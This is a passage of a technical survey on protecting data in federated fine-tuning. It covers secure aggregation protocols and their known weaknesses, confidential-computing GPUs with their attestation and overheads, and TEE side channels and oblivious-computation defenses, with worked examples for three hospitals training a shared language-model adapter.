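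The 2017 protocol scales poorly to large federations because every participant shares a mask with every other. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (2020) introduced SecAgg+, a version in which each participant shares masks with only a small random set of neighbors. Later designs also reduced the number of exchanges. In One-shot Private Aggregation (OPA), each participant sends the server a single masked update and gives pieces of its key to a small committee of other participants. The committee combines the pieces so that the server can remove the masks only from the total. DisAgg uses no masks. Each participant splits its update into pieces, each committee member adds up the pieces it receives, and the server combines those partial sums.

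The table shows how computation grows, ignoring constant factors, according to Mehmood and colleagues. N is the number of participants, M is the number of values in an update, A is the size of the committee, and λ is a security setting, which is 2,048 in their tests.

| Protocol | Each participant | Server | Each committee member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonawitz and colleagues | MN + N² | MN² | No committee |
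| SecAgg+ | M log N + log² N | MN log N + N log² N | No committee |
| OPA | λM + A | NM + A log A | λN |
| DisAgg | M log A | M log A | NM |

Mehmood and colleagues report that DisAgg was 4.6 times as fast as OPA with 100,000 participants on 5G connections and 100,000 numbers per update. They measured the computation on one machine and estimated transfer times from the amount of data. As the last column suggests, DisAgg shifts work to the committee. With a million participants and a million numbers per update, each committee member would download more than 12 GB per round in the fastest setting, against about 32 MB in OPA. With a larger committee, DisAgg would cut this to 269 MB and still be three times as fast as OPA, but that is a lot for a phone to download each round.

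Some designs also use committees to check the server's work. In Willow, a one-shot protocol from 2025, a committee verifies that the server added correctly, and the committee's workload grows in proportion to the number of participants. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) replaces this check with a short cryptographic proof. For 8 million participants, the proof is under 60 KB and takes less than a second to check. Hafezi and colleagues also found and closed a gap in Willow's security proof.

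These protocols differ in security as well as speed. *TACITA* (Madathil, Lazzaretti and colleagues, 2025) argues that Willow and OPA let the server manipulate the aggregation and so offer differential privacy at best. In TACITA, participants sign their inputs, which prevents this, but they need a trusted directory of one another's keys. Three hospitals with steady connections could use the 2017 protocol and do without most of this later work.

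### Sums over too few participants

Even a perfect protocol hides a hospital's update only among the others in the sum, so if three hospitals contribute, two of them can cooperate to work out the third's update. The threshold t is the main countermeasure, because participants refuse to unmask a sum with fewer than t contributions. If c of the contributors collude with the server, the sum still hides each honest update among at least t − c honest ones.

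A malicious server can reach the threshold by inventing participants. If it plays the parts of B and C, it receives all the pieces of A's keys and can unmask A's update. For the malicious case, Bonawitz and colleagues therefore require a public key infrastructure, a directory in which each participant registers its own key and nobody can register for someone else. Three hospitals can exchange keys when they sign their contract, but this is much harder to arrange for millions of phones whose owners don't know one another.

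The sum of a few participants' updates is also still a gradient, or close to one. If three hospitals each send the gradient of one batch, the coordinator gets the gradient of a batch three times as large, and gradient inversion may still recover text from it. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) points out that an attacker without background knowledge would be unlikely to know whose data it was. This gives phone users some protection, but clinical notes often mention the hospital or its doctors, which could reveal where the text came from.

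### The same participants over many rounds

The proof by Bonawitz and colleagues covers one sum at a time, but in practice the server sees a new sum every round, often with different participants. Suppose the updates from A, B and C stay at 3, 5 and 7, and the server receives the sum for A and B (8), then for B and C (12), then for A and C (10). The server can recover A's update by adding the two sums that include A, subtracting the third, and halving the result: (8 + 10 − 12) / 2 = 3.

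*Securing Secure Aggregation* (So et al., 2021) showed that if the server picks participants at random and their updates don't change, it can almost certainly reconstruct every individual update despite secure aggregation, after about as many rounds as there are participants. Real updates do change between rounds, but they change less as training converges or if a dishonest server keeps sending out the same model.

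Their countermeasure is to choose participants in fixed batches, so that the members of a batch take part together or not at all. The server then gets the total for a batch and never a single update, however it combines its sums. This reduces the number of participants per round and slows training, because a batch has to sit out whenever one of its members is unavailable. In experiments on two standard image collections, accuracy was almost the same as with random selection.

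How much the sums from different rounds reveal when combined depends on the federation. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, note that in very large deployments a phone will probably take part only once, which leaves little to combine. The three hospitals normally take part in every round, but combining their sums doesn't isolate any one hospital's update while the members stay the same. If one hospital misses a round late in training, subtracting that round's sum from the previous one approximates the missing hospital's update.

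### Membership inference on a single sum

*Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) tests whether summing the updates of 60 or 90 participants hides each one. It treats the other participants' updates as random noise that hides the one of interest. The server knows two possible updates for one participant, sees the sum from a single round, and has to decide which update the sum contains.

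For a model with only 210 parameters, trained on the 30,162 records of the ADULT dataset, both kinds of error could be as low as 0.5% at the same time. This held for sums of updates from 60 to 90 participants, and adding participants helped only slightly. The server did even better with a 7,850-parameter model trained on images of handwritten digits.

The number of parameters explains the result. Each parameter gives the server only a faint hint, but the hints add up. Ngo and colleagues measure the distance between the two candidate updates relative to the spread of everyone else's, and show that for the pair that is easiest to tell apart, this distance Δ is at least roughly

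Δ ≥ 2 √(d / n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of other participants. An attacker is close to guessing when Δ is near zero and almost never wrong when it is above 6 or so. With 210 parameters and 59 others, the bound is already 3.8. The hospitals have two others each and millions of parameters, so it runs into the thousands. Summing the model in smaller chunks doesn't help, because the leaks from the chunks add up too.

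The test favors the attacker because Ngo and colleagues chose the most distinguishable pair of updates they could find, and the server could simulate typical updates from the same population. A real coordinator wouldn't have two exact candidates for a hospital's update, and telling two updates apart is easier than reconstructing a note. Even so, the result disproves the common assumption that the sum is private on its own. Ngo and colleagues recommend adding noise, as differential privacy does.

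### Different models for different participants

A malicious server can also manipulate the updates that go into the sum. In an attack described by Pasquini and colleagues, the server sends the target the real model and everyone else a model altered so that its gradient is always zero. If C is the target, A and B now have updates of 0. They send 0 + 10 + 4 = 14 and 0 − 10 + 6 = −4, and C sends −3 as before. The masks cancel, so the total is C's update, 7. The attack takes one round and works with any number of participants.

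A and B could notice that their gradients are entirely zero and refuse to continue. Pasquini and colleagues therefore built a second, stealthier attack that zeroes the gradient of only a couple of parameters for A and B. It alters C's model so that those parameters get a nonzero gradient only if a particular record is in C's batch. On three image collections, the attack detected the record with about 99% accuracy for batches of up to 128 images, and more than 96% in the worst case. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* argues that active attacks are either detectable or preventable. Preventing this attack would probably work better than trying to detect it, because honest updates also contain many zeros.

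Participants can prevent both attacks by checking that they all received the same model, which *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, also recommends. Pasquini and colleagues describe two ways to do it:

- Each participant signs a hash (a short fingerprint) of the model it received and sends it to the others through the server. If the hashes differ, they stop. This can cost an extra exchange in every round.
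- Each pair computes its mask from both the shared secret and the model it received. If A and B received different models, their masks no longer match and the server's total is meaningless. This costs no extra exchange.

Both need the key directory, because without it the server could forge the other participants' messages. Neither helps if the server sends everyone the same malicious model, such as one that makes a single example's gradient outweigh the rest of the batch. The checks also don't suit asynchronous training, in which participants work on different versions of the model by design. Pasquini and colleagues considered an efficient fix for that case an open problem.

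### Google's deployment on Android phones

*Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) describes how Google trains Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that predicts which text a user wants to select. Phones train on local data, and every update passes through secure aggregation. The statistics that engineers use to debug the training are also securely aggregated, since they could otherwise easily leak information. Google's training software checks in advance that updates and statistics will be aggregated this way, and Android's Private Compute Core, a protected environment on the phone, enforces it locally.

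Two changes made this practical at Google's scale. A newer protocol made each phone's work grow with the logarithm of the number of participants instead of in proportion to it. The server also adjusts how long it waits for slow phones before continuing without them. Each parameter takes 12 bits in the masked sum. Hartmann and Kairouz don't say how many phones take part in a round.

In addition to using secure aggregation, Google has each phone limit the size of its update and add a little noise before masking it. When Google's researchers planted test strings in the training data, models trained with the noise memorized them less than half as much as models trained with secure aggregation alone. The formal differential privacy guarantee is weak, with an epsilon in the hundreds (a smaller epsilon means a stronger guarantee).

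Hartmann and Kairouz acknowledge that the guarantee assumes an honest-but-curious server. A malicious server could tamper with the key exchange or add fake phones that contribute no noise. A key directory would address these weaknesses, but without one, a phone's owner still has to trust Google to run the protocol as described.

Google has since used the same combination for its keyboard, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023). But phones have to stay online through several exchanges, which has limited wider use, according to Google Research's post *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026). The post presents a replacement in which each phone sends a single message and the server does its part inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Google is using it to collect statistics on how well Android's on-device safety filters work, not for training.

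## Training inside protected hardware

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's adapter from the coordinator, but the cloud company that rents out the GPUs can still read the notes, activations and gradients in its machines' memory. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are the main practical defense against this. They don't change the arithmetic of training, so they don't reduce accuracy. However, they slow training down, and the hospital has to trust the chipmakers instead of the cloud company.

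Older TEEs such as Intel's SGX protect part of a single program. In 2018, SGX gave that program at most 128 MB of protected memory, far too little for a language model. Newer TEEs, such as Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, so ordinary training software runs in them unmodified. NVIDIA released the first commercial GPU TEE with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept the feature in its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. A GPU TEE needs a protected virtual machine on the main processor to control the GPU.

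### A protected run from launch to export

Suppose one hospital rents a server with a single H100. The cloud company first starts a confidential virtual machine for it, using TDX or SEV-SNP. The processor generates a new key for that machine, and the memory controller uses it to encrypt whatever the machine writes to its private memory. The host's operating system and hypervisor never get the key, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext. The hardware also detects attempts to alter the memory or restore an old copy. As the machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads, so the hospital can later check what is running.

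The GPU also has to start in confidential mode, which takes effect only after a reset. It then runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA. The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine and a processor on the GPU agree on a master secret and derive session keys from it to protect everything that passes between them. Gu and colleagues list 44 session keys on an H100, with separate keys for each direction of traffic and for different parts of the GPU.

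Confidential mode also turns on a firewall. Normally, the host's administrators can read the GPU's control registers and memory over PCIe. The firewall keeps the host out of the protected region of the GPU's memory, where the training data is in plaintext. It also restricts access to the registers. When Gu and colleagues scanned the register space of an H100 in confidential mode, 99.78% of their reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and there is no public documentation of what those fields contain.

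Before any notes arrive, the hospital needs evidence that all this is in place. Attestation provides it, in the form of signed statements from the hardware about which software is running. For the virtual machine, the processor signs the hash from the launch, and the hospital checks the signature using the processor maker's public key. For the GPU, the process is longer:

1. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU at the factory and issues a certificate for it.
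2. The GPU combines that secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, and uses the second key to sign a report of what it has loaded.
3. Software in the virtual machine checks a chain of five certificates that ends at NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a forged one.
4. The software asks an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
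5. It compares the report with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver. If they match, the user can declare the GPU ready for work.

The hospital therefore relies on NVIDIA for the GPU's identity, the reference values and information about revoked certificates. Much of the firmware is also closed-source, so Gu and colleagues had to work out how parts of the system behave by intercepting its messages and reading NVIDIA's patents.

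The hospital encrypts the notes before uploading them to the cloud company's storage. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes how to unlock them. Its example is a licensed model's weights, but the same steps work for training data. The hospital gives the data key to a key broker, a program that runs in its own confidential virtual machine and has a policy that specifies which software may receive the key. The training machine sends its attestation to the broker. If the attestation satisfies the policy, the broker sends the key, and the training machine decrypts the notes in its private memory. An operator who starts an altered copy of the machine gets the encrypted files but no key.

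A launch measurement covers only what the machine loads at launch, so it misses a training program that starts later. Confidential AI had this problem in its own product. Different programs on one server produced identical attestations, so any of them could have fetched another's secrets. The company now ties each key to a particular program and its settings, and the hospital should check that its own policy does the same. The hospital also has to read the program, because attestation shows which code is running but not whether the code is safe. An approved program that writes unencrypted data to a shared disk would still get the key.

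During training, the GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory directly. The driver encrypts each batch and places it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can access. The GPU copies the batch from there, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it in its protected region. Data returning to the main processor goes through the same steps in the opposite direction. Each message uses a new counter value, so an attacker can't replay an old message.

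Checkpoints and the finished adapter need protection too, because the TEE's encryption doesn't cover data that leaves the virtual machine. The training program has to encrypt them in private memory before writing them to disk, or send them over TLS. If the hospital skips this step, the checkpoints are readable in the operator's storage. After training, resetting the GPU deletes the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before the host can access it again.

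| Key | Who holds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Memory key | The main processor | Encrypts the virtual machine's private memory |
| Device identity key | The GPU, from the factory | Shows that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA product |
| Session keys | The GPU and the driver in the virtual machine | Protect data and commands between them |
| Data key | The hospital and its key broker, then the virtual machine after attestation | Decrypts the notes |
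| Export keys | The virtual machine and whoever receives the files | Protect checkpoints and the adapter |

The cloud company holds none of these keys.

### What the operator can still see

The operator still knows when the hospital trains, for how long, and how much data moves to and from the disk. It can also stop the run at any time, since TDX, SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential mode do not guarantee that a job will finish.

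It can also see some information about the commands the virtual machine sends to the GPU. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands but leaves their headers in plaintext in shared memory. A header shows how many pieces a command has, which can reveal the type of a multi-piece command with high accuracy. The operator can also change the pointers that track which command comes next, which could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. Timing also leaks a little information, since in 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU's control processor, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less.

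None of these leaks exposed the content of a note. The study's largest gap concerns the path that carries the training data, which closed NVIDIA software handles. Gu and colleagues could watch this software fetch keys and call encryption functions but could not confirm that it protects everything it should. They say their description of the path is an informed guess. The next section describes other researchers' attacks on TEEs themselves.

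### Where the time goes

A protected run must encrypt data at four boundaries. The measurements in the table come from Asad and Grunseid, who compared B200 GPUs with and without confidential mode on the same server.

| Boundary | What crosses it during training | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Host memory | Notes, tokens, checkpoints | Not measured separately |
| Link from host to GPU (PCIe) | Batches, checkpoints | About 10 GB per second in the best tests |
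| Command channel | The instruction to start each GPU program | 15.7 microseconds per program instead of 3.45 |
| Links between GPUs (NVLink) | Activations, gradients | 156 GB per second instead of 185 when GPUs sum their data |

The multiplications run at full speed because they happen on plaintext inside the GPU. Protection slows training only when data or commands cross a boundary, because one side has to encrypt them and the other has to decrypt them. Asad and Grunseid found almost no slowdown in the GPU's computation. Confidential mode reserved a fixed 700 MB of the B200's memory, and power use did not rise.

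A hospital that trains an adapter on one GPU sends little data across these boundaries. A 2,048-token note takes up about 8 KB as tokens, so even the slow PCIe path moves it almost instantly. The command channel adds more delay. If a training step started 10,000 GPU programs, an extra 12 microseconds for each would add 0.12 seconds to the step.

The slowdown from confidential mode grows quickly when the model doesn't fit in the GPU's memory. *PipeLLM* (2024) reports an experiment that trained LoRA adapters in confidential mode, with batches large enough to force the software to swap data between the GPU and the host. Throughput fell by 14.0% for OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, and by 36.2% for OPT-30B, which means the OPT-30B job takes about 57% longer. The hospitals' 8-billion-parameter model needs only about 16 GB in a 16-bit format, so small batches should let them avoid swapping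 on an 80 GB H100.

### Two very different measurements with several GPUs

Training on several GPUs adds traffic between them. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the most common arrangement, in which every GPU has a full copy of the model and works on its own examples. During or after each backward pass, the GPUs combine their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With n GPUs, adding up the pieces takes n − 1 steps, and distributing the totals takes n − 1 more. In every step, each GPU encrypts the piece it sends and decrypts the piece it receives.

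PyTorch, a widely used training library, doesn't wait for the whole gradient. It sends the gradient in k chunks as they become ready, so that communication overlaps with computation. Each GPU therefore performs this many encryptions and decryptions in one training step:

4 · k · (n − 1)

On four GPUs, the image classifier ResNet-50 sends 5 chunks and needs 60 operations. GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, sends 142 chunks and needs 1,704 operations.

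Lee and colleagues found that protection made a training step on four GPUs 8.68 times as long on average across six models, ranging from 3.29 times for ResNet-50 to 41.6 times for GPT-2-XL. On eight GPUs the average rose to 16 times. Sending gradients in larger chunks reduced the slowdown. When chunks grew from 44 MB to about 430 MB, the number of transfers for GPT-2-XL fell from 145 to 9, while each transfer took only 1.6 times as long. Total encryption time fell by 90%, and the slowdown on four GPUs fell to 3.03 times. Doubling the chunk size beyond that made things worse, because it saved only one more transfer and each transfer took much longer.

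Asad and Grunseid measured a much smaller cost. They trained on eight B200s in one server with TDX, splitting each model across the GPUs. A 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds per step with protection and 13.95 without, when it used bf16. That is 13% longer:

10 days × 15.8 / 13.95 ≈ 11.3 days

A run that would take ten days without protection takes about a day and eight hours longer with it. A mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion parameters, which uses only some of them for each token, took 11% longer. With FP8, an 8-bit format, a 41-billion-parameter model took 18.0 seconds instead of 14.5, or 24% longer.

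The two studies differ mainly because they encrypted the traffic between GPUs in different ways. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for this kind of confidential training, so Lee and colleagues emulated it with their own encryption programs, which ran on the GPUs' general-purpose cores. Asad and Grunseid used the link encryption that NVIDIA provides on Blackwell.

Lee and colleagues checked their emulation against a real H100 in confidential mode. It came within 16% for the image classifiers and about 1.3% for the language models. But the test used only one GPU, so it couldn't validate the emulation of gradient exchange between GPUs, which produced the large slowdowns.

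Their own results suggest that real hardware would do much better. Without protection, exchanging gradients took at most 2.6% of the time for a GPT-2-XL training step. On the B200s, encryption made summing data across GPUs about 19% slower. If the same slowdown applied to GPT-2-XL, each step would take about half a percent longer. The workload also exaggerated the effect, because each GPU processed one example at a time and so did little computation relative to the overhead. The 41.6 figure is therefore a poor estimate for anyone renting Blackwell GPUs today. Sending fewer, larger messages is still sensible, since Asad and Grunseid found that protection roughly quadrupled the delay for small writes between GPUs, from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

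The smaller figures need some caution too. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing services and so benefits when the overhead looks low. Their comparisons were sound in that each used the same server and disks and changed only the protection. But they did not measure attestation or startup time, and they trained in-house models.

They attribute the entire training slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs, but their numbers don't fully support this. At the speeds they measured, even a step that only summed data across GPUs would take about 19% longer, which is less than the 24% for FP8. (Their table gives the loss of speed as 10%, but a drop from 185 to 156 GB per second is 16%, which makes each transfer about 19% longer.) They measured those speeds on four GPUs and trained on eight, which may account for some of the gap, and slower small messages probably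 account for more. They also explain the FP8 result by saying that traffic takes up more of a shorter step, but without protection their FP8 step was slightly longer than the bf16 one. For planning, the 10 to 13% slowdown for bf16 seems reasonable, and the FP8 figure is a reason to test before committing to that format.

Performance figures for running finished models (inference) don't apply to training. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises 98% of unprotected performance for inference. Asad and Grunseid found a similar performance loss of 1 to 3% for well-configured inference, well below the losses they found for training.

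### Limits on scale

NVIDIA leaves NVLink between H100s unencrypted for speed, even in Protected PCIe, its mode for using several of them at once. NVIDIA made this mode generally available for servers with eight Hopper GPUs. It avoids most of the overhead that Lee and colleagues measured, but its security depends on nobody tapping the connections between GPUs. Lee and colleagues also point out that it works only with all eight GPUs, which is inconvenient for groups that can afford fewer.

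Blackwell's link encryption solves the problem within one server, but training across servers is harder. Large training clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. According to Asad and Grunseid, confidential mode blocks this direct access. Data has to go instead from the GPU to its server's main processor, across the network to the other server's main processor, and then to the destination GPU, with encryption and decryption along the way.

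The PCIe results suggest the scale of the problem when GPUs in different servers exchange gradients, although the tests didn't measure this case. If a GPU has to send 10 GB of gradients to another server in each step, moving them out of the GPU at 10 GB per second takes about one second, and moving them into the other GPU takes another, not counting time on the network. More processor threads don't help, because the current software encrypts each GPU's traffic on a single core. In one test, data moved from the host to the GPU at only 3.5 GB per second, compared with 51.6 GB per second without protection.

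A newer standard called TDISP is meant to remove this detour. It lets a virtual machine check a device and then admit it to the protected area, so the device can read private memory directly over a hardware-encrypted link. Both the processor and the device must support it. Gu and colleagues report that early support for link encryption and device authentication reached Linux in February 2026, but that NVIDIA's drivers for both Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers.

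Another approach is to make the protected area bigger. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every link among the 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes its performance as comparable to running without encryption, but gives no training measurements to support this. Training a model across several racks would still involve sending data between them over a network.

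### Splitting the work between a TEE and ordinary GPUs

Before GPUs had a confidential mode, researchers tried to combine a protected main processor with fast but unprotected GPUs. The protected processor kept the sensitive data and sent the GPU only disguised versions of it.

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) speeds up inference in a trusted execution environment (TEE) by sending the linear operations, which make up most of a neural network's computation, to a GPU without revealing the private input. Suppose the weight is 3 and the private input is 5. The TEE adds a random mask of 10 and sends 15 to the GPU, which returns 3 × 15 = 45. The TEE then subtracts 3 × 10 = 30 to get 15, which is 3 × 5. As in secure aggregation, the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, so the masked input reveals nothing about the real one. The TEE computes the nonlinear parts itself, which made up about 1.5% of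 the computation in one of the networks tested.

A dishonest GPU could also return wrong answers. To check that a matrix C is the product of A and B, the TEE picks a random vector s and tests whether Cs equals A(Bs). For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, this check takes about 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion for multiplying A and B in the standard way. With both protections, Slalom ran 4 to 11 times as fast as a TEE alone.

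Slalom didn't extend to training because of its masking. Calculating 3 × 10 takes as much computation as calculating 3 × 5, so the TEE saves time only if it calculates the corrections in advance. But training changes the weights after every batch. If the weight changes from 3 to 4, the stored 30 is useless, and the TEE has to do the whole multiplication again. Tramèr and Boneh also noted that rounding numbers to integers is harder during training and that their method doesn't hide the weights from the GPU.

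*Goten* (Ng, Chow and colleagues, 2021) made training possible by using several servers. Data owners send their examples to TEEs, which outsource the linear layers to GPUs on three servers. Goten trained VGG-11, an image classifier, 6.84 times as fast as a system that used only a TEE. The paper also describes a two-server version with half the throughput. The protection depends on the servers not sharing the data they receive with one another. Three hospitals could perhaps meet this condition by renting from three competing cloud companies, but not by renting three servers from one.

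*DarKnight* (2022) also disguises data in a TEE before sending it to GPUs, and reports an average training speedup of 6.5 times over a TEE alone. The paper describes the system as robust against colluding malicious GPUs. However, *3LegRace* (Niu, Ali and Avestimehr, 2021) groups an earlier version with Goten because its privacy fails if the machines collude. Both descriptions may be correct if the system tolerates only a limited number of colluding GPUs.

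3LegRace needs only one TEE and one GPU. It works because the channels of an image, and of a network's activations, tend to resemble one another. If one channel is (10, 20, 30) and another is (21, 39, 61), the second is twice the first plus a small remainder of (1, −1, 1). The TEE keeps the shared pattern, which contains most of the information and takes little computation to process. It adds a little random noise to the remainders and sends them to the GPU, which does most of the arithmetic. The TEE then adds the GPU's result to its own, applies the nonlinear step, and splits the data again for the next layer.

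This made training up to 7.6 times as fast as with a TEE alone for VGG networks and 5.8 times as fast for ResNets. Unlike Slalom's masks, the noise doesn't hide the remainders completely. Niu and colleagues limit the leak with a differential privacy guarantee and show that the method needs much less noise than if the GPU received the whole input. They tested it on image networks, and it isn't clear that a language model's activations have enough redundancy for it to work as well.

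These speedups are also relative to a slow baseline. Tramèr and Boneh report that an unprotected GPU is at least 50 times as fast as their TEE. If that ratio held for training, a system seven times as fast as the TEE would still be about seven times slower than an ordinary GPU, whereas Blackwell's confidential mode adds 10 to 24% overhead. Splitting the work is therefore mainly useful to people whose GPUs have no confidential mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) splits the work similarly on such GPUs, but does so to certify that a training run applied differential privacy, with the TEE rechecking a random sample of the GPU's work.

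## Checking where protected hardware leaks

A confidential virtual machine keeps its memory encrypted, but the cloud company still runs the server. The company decides when the virtual machine runs, manages the memory it uses, and runs its own software on the same processor. Its technicians can also open the case. Intel and AMD promise to protect customers against only some of what the company can do with this access.

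### Attacks the makers exclude

The main exclusion is side channels, which leak information through timing, memory access patterns or physical signals. According to *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026), Intel's threat model for TDX excludes side channels in parts of the processor that customers share with the host, such as caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data). Software developers have to deal with those themselves. AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP excludes attacks in which the hypervisor monitors which parts of memory a virtual machine uses. Both companies also exclude tampering with the memory hardware.

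The makers don't treat an excluded attack as a defect, so even after the attack is published they may never issue a patch, and attestation can still report the machine as fully up to date.

### Reading words from memory addresses

A language model first looks up a note's tokens in the embedding table, which has one row of numbers per token. Suppose a tiny table has four rows, for "patient", "denies", "chest" and "cancer", and the operator sees the program read rows 1 and 4. The operator can't decrypt either row, but the vocabulary of an open model is public, so the operator knows that the note contains "patient" and "cancer".

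In Llama-3.1-8B, each row of the token embedding table has 4,096 values and takes up 8 KB in a 16-bit format. Processors usually manage memory in 4 KB pages, so an operator who learns only which pages the program accessed can tell which token it looked up. Smaller models fit several rows on a page, but cache attacks can locate an access to within 64 bytes.

*LAORAM* (2021) describes the same problem in recommendation systems, where a row might stand for a type of film and an access to that row reveals a user's taste. Later attacks targeted language models. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a cache side channel to expose the input and output text of models running on a local machine, and *Spill The Beans* (2025) also leaked tokens through the processor's cache.

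The observer has more chances during training than during a single use of a finished model, because the program rereads the same notes in every pass over the data. If the table is being trained, the program also writes to the rows it has just read. Freezing the table removes these writes, but the forward pass still reads the rows.

The hospitals' embedding table would be in GPU memory, which helps if, as Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume in *OTRO*, the host can't see which addresses a GPU reads in confidential mode. But the tokenizer also looks things up in tables, and it normally runs on the main processor.

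Acting as a malicious cloud host, Hornetz and colleagues watched a program tokenize text inside a TDX virtual machine. They tried to recover 500 single-sentence questions, observing each one once and using another language model to clean up the results. The recovered text was on average 91.5% similar to the original with Llama 3.2's tokenizer and 94.2% with Gemma 3's. They recovered more than half of the questions exactly. In a second test, which used invented personal profiles and no cleanup, they recovered US Social Security numbers from 90.8% of the profiles with Llama 3.2 and 99.8% with Gemma 3.

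This attack targeted inference, and it needed about six hours of preparation in which the host sent thousands of its own texts to the program. It wouldn't transfer directly to training, because a training program doesn't accept text from strangers. But tokenizing training notes involves the same kind of lookups, so the notes could still leak. The hospitals could avoid this particular leak by tokenizing the notes on their own machines before encrypting and uploading them.

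### Hiding the access pattern

A computation is data-oblivious if its memory accesses depend only on public information, such as the length of the input. To fetch row 3 of a four-row table obliviously, a program reads all four rows and keeps the third. It selects that row with a processor instruction that runs the same way whether or not it copies the value, so the operator sees the same four reads whichever row the program needs.

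Reading the whole table for every lookup is slow when the table is large. Llama-3.1-8B's embedding table has 128,256 rows, or about 1 GB, so looking up the tokens of one 2,048-token note this way would mean reading more than 2 TB. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) is a general method that reads less data from large tables. It adds dummy reads and keeps reshuffling the data, so an observer learns how many accesses the program made but not which items it looked up.

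Most of a neural network needs no protection against leaks through memory addresses. Multiplying by a full weight matrix reads every weight, whatever the input, so the addresses reveal nothing about the input. The leaks come from steps that choose what to read based on the input, including table lookups and methods that skip part of the network.

*Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) presents oblivious versions of particular learning algorithms instead of running them on top of a general ORAM. *OLIVE* (2022) protects a federated server that adds up updates inside a TEE. If participants send only their largest changes to save bandwidth, the memory positions the server writes to reveal which parameters each participant changed, so *OLIVE* hides those positions with oblivious algorithms. *LAORAM* adapts ORAM to embedding tables,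 using the fact that the rows needed for training are known in advance.

The most ambitious of these systems, TENNOR (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026), trains networks that choose among up to hundreds of thousands of labels. Scoring every label for every example is slow, so ordinary software picks a few output neurons that are likely to matter for each example. The choice depends on the data, so reading only those neurons leaks information. TENNOR instead collects the requests from a whole batch, reads all the stored neurons in a fixed order, and uses oblivious sorting to get the right ones to each example.

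Qu and colleagues ran it in a TDX virtual machine on Google's cloud with 44 processor threads and batches of 32 examples. They timed 1,280 examples per dataset and used the result to estimate the time for a full pass.

| Dataset | Labels | One batch with general ORAM | One batch with TENNOR | One pass over the data with TENNOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki10-31K | 30,938 | 2.6 hours | 4 minutes | 30.5 hours |
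| Amazon subset | 92,814 | 16 hours | 12 minutes | 11 days |
| WikiLSHTC-325K | 325,056 | 208 hours | 26 minutes | 2.8 years |

The paper's abstract reports that TENNOR cuts a 208-hour run to about 26 minutes, but that "run" is a single batch. One pass over the largest dataset would still take 2.8 years, so training on it remains impractical. The paper also doesn't compare TENNOR with unprotected training, so the speedups don't show how much obliviousness slows training.

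TENNOR also treats the positions of the nonzero input features as public. In a dataset whose features are words, those positions reveal which words a document contains, the same leak as in the embedding example. Qu and colleagues describe an extra step that hides the positions by processing every feature. They estimate that it would add at most 0.07% to the running time, but they did not include it in their measurements.

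Obliviousness adds much less overhead for tables that never change. For tokenizer lookups, Hornetz and colleagues measured an overhead of 53 to 369 times with an existing oblivious data structure. Lee and colleagues found that even a tuned standard ORAM made the tokenizer 19.3 times slower. Moving the tokenizer to the GPU, where the host can't observe it, made it 632 times slower. Their system, OTRO, keeps several shuffled copies of the tables and rebuilds used ones in the background while the GPU works on earlier parts of the text. For prompts of the length common in production, users waited no longer for the first word than without protection. OTRO requires read-only tables, so it would suit a tokenizer or perhaps a frozen embedding table, but not a table that training updates.

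### Timing and disabled profiling tools

Oblivious programs can still leak through timing, which Qu and colleagues leave out of scope. In training, length is the simplest thing to leak, because a program that doesn't pad its notes to a common size takes longer to process the long ones. OTRO doesn't hide text length either.

A GPU's performance counters, which record how busy the parts of the chip are, could give an attacker more detail. NVIDIA says that its confidential mode disables all of them to prevent their use in side-channel attacks, so profilers that depend on them to find slow steps don't work there. A separate developer mode turns the counters back on but switches off the security protections. Engineers can use it to tune a program on invented notes, but the hospital should confirm that the real run doesn't use it.

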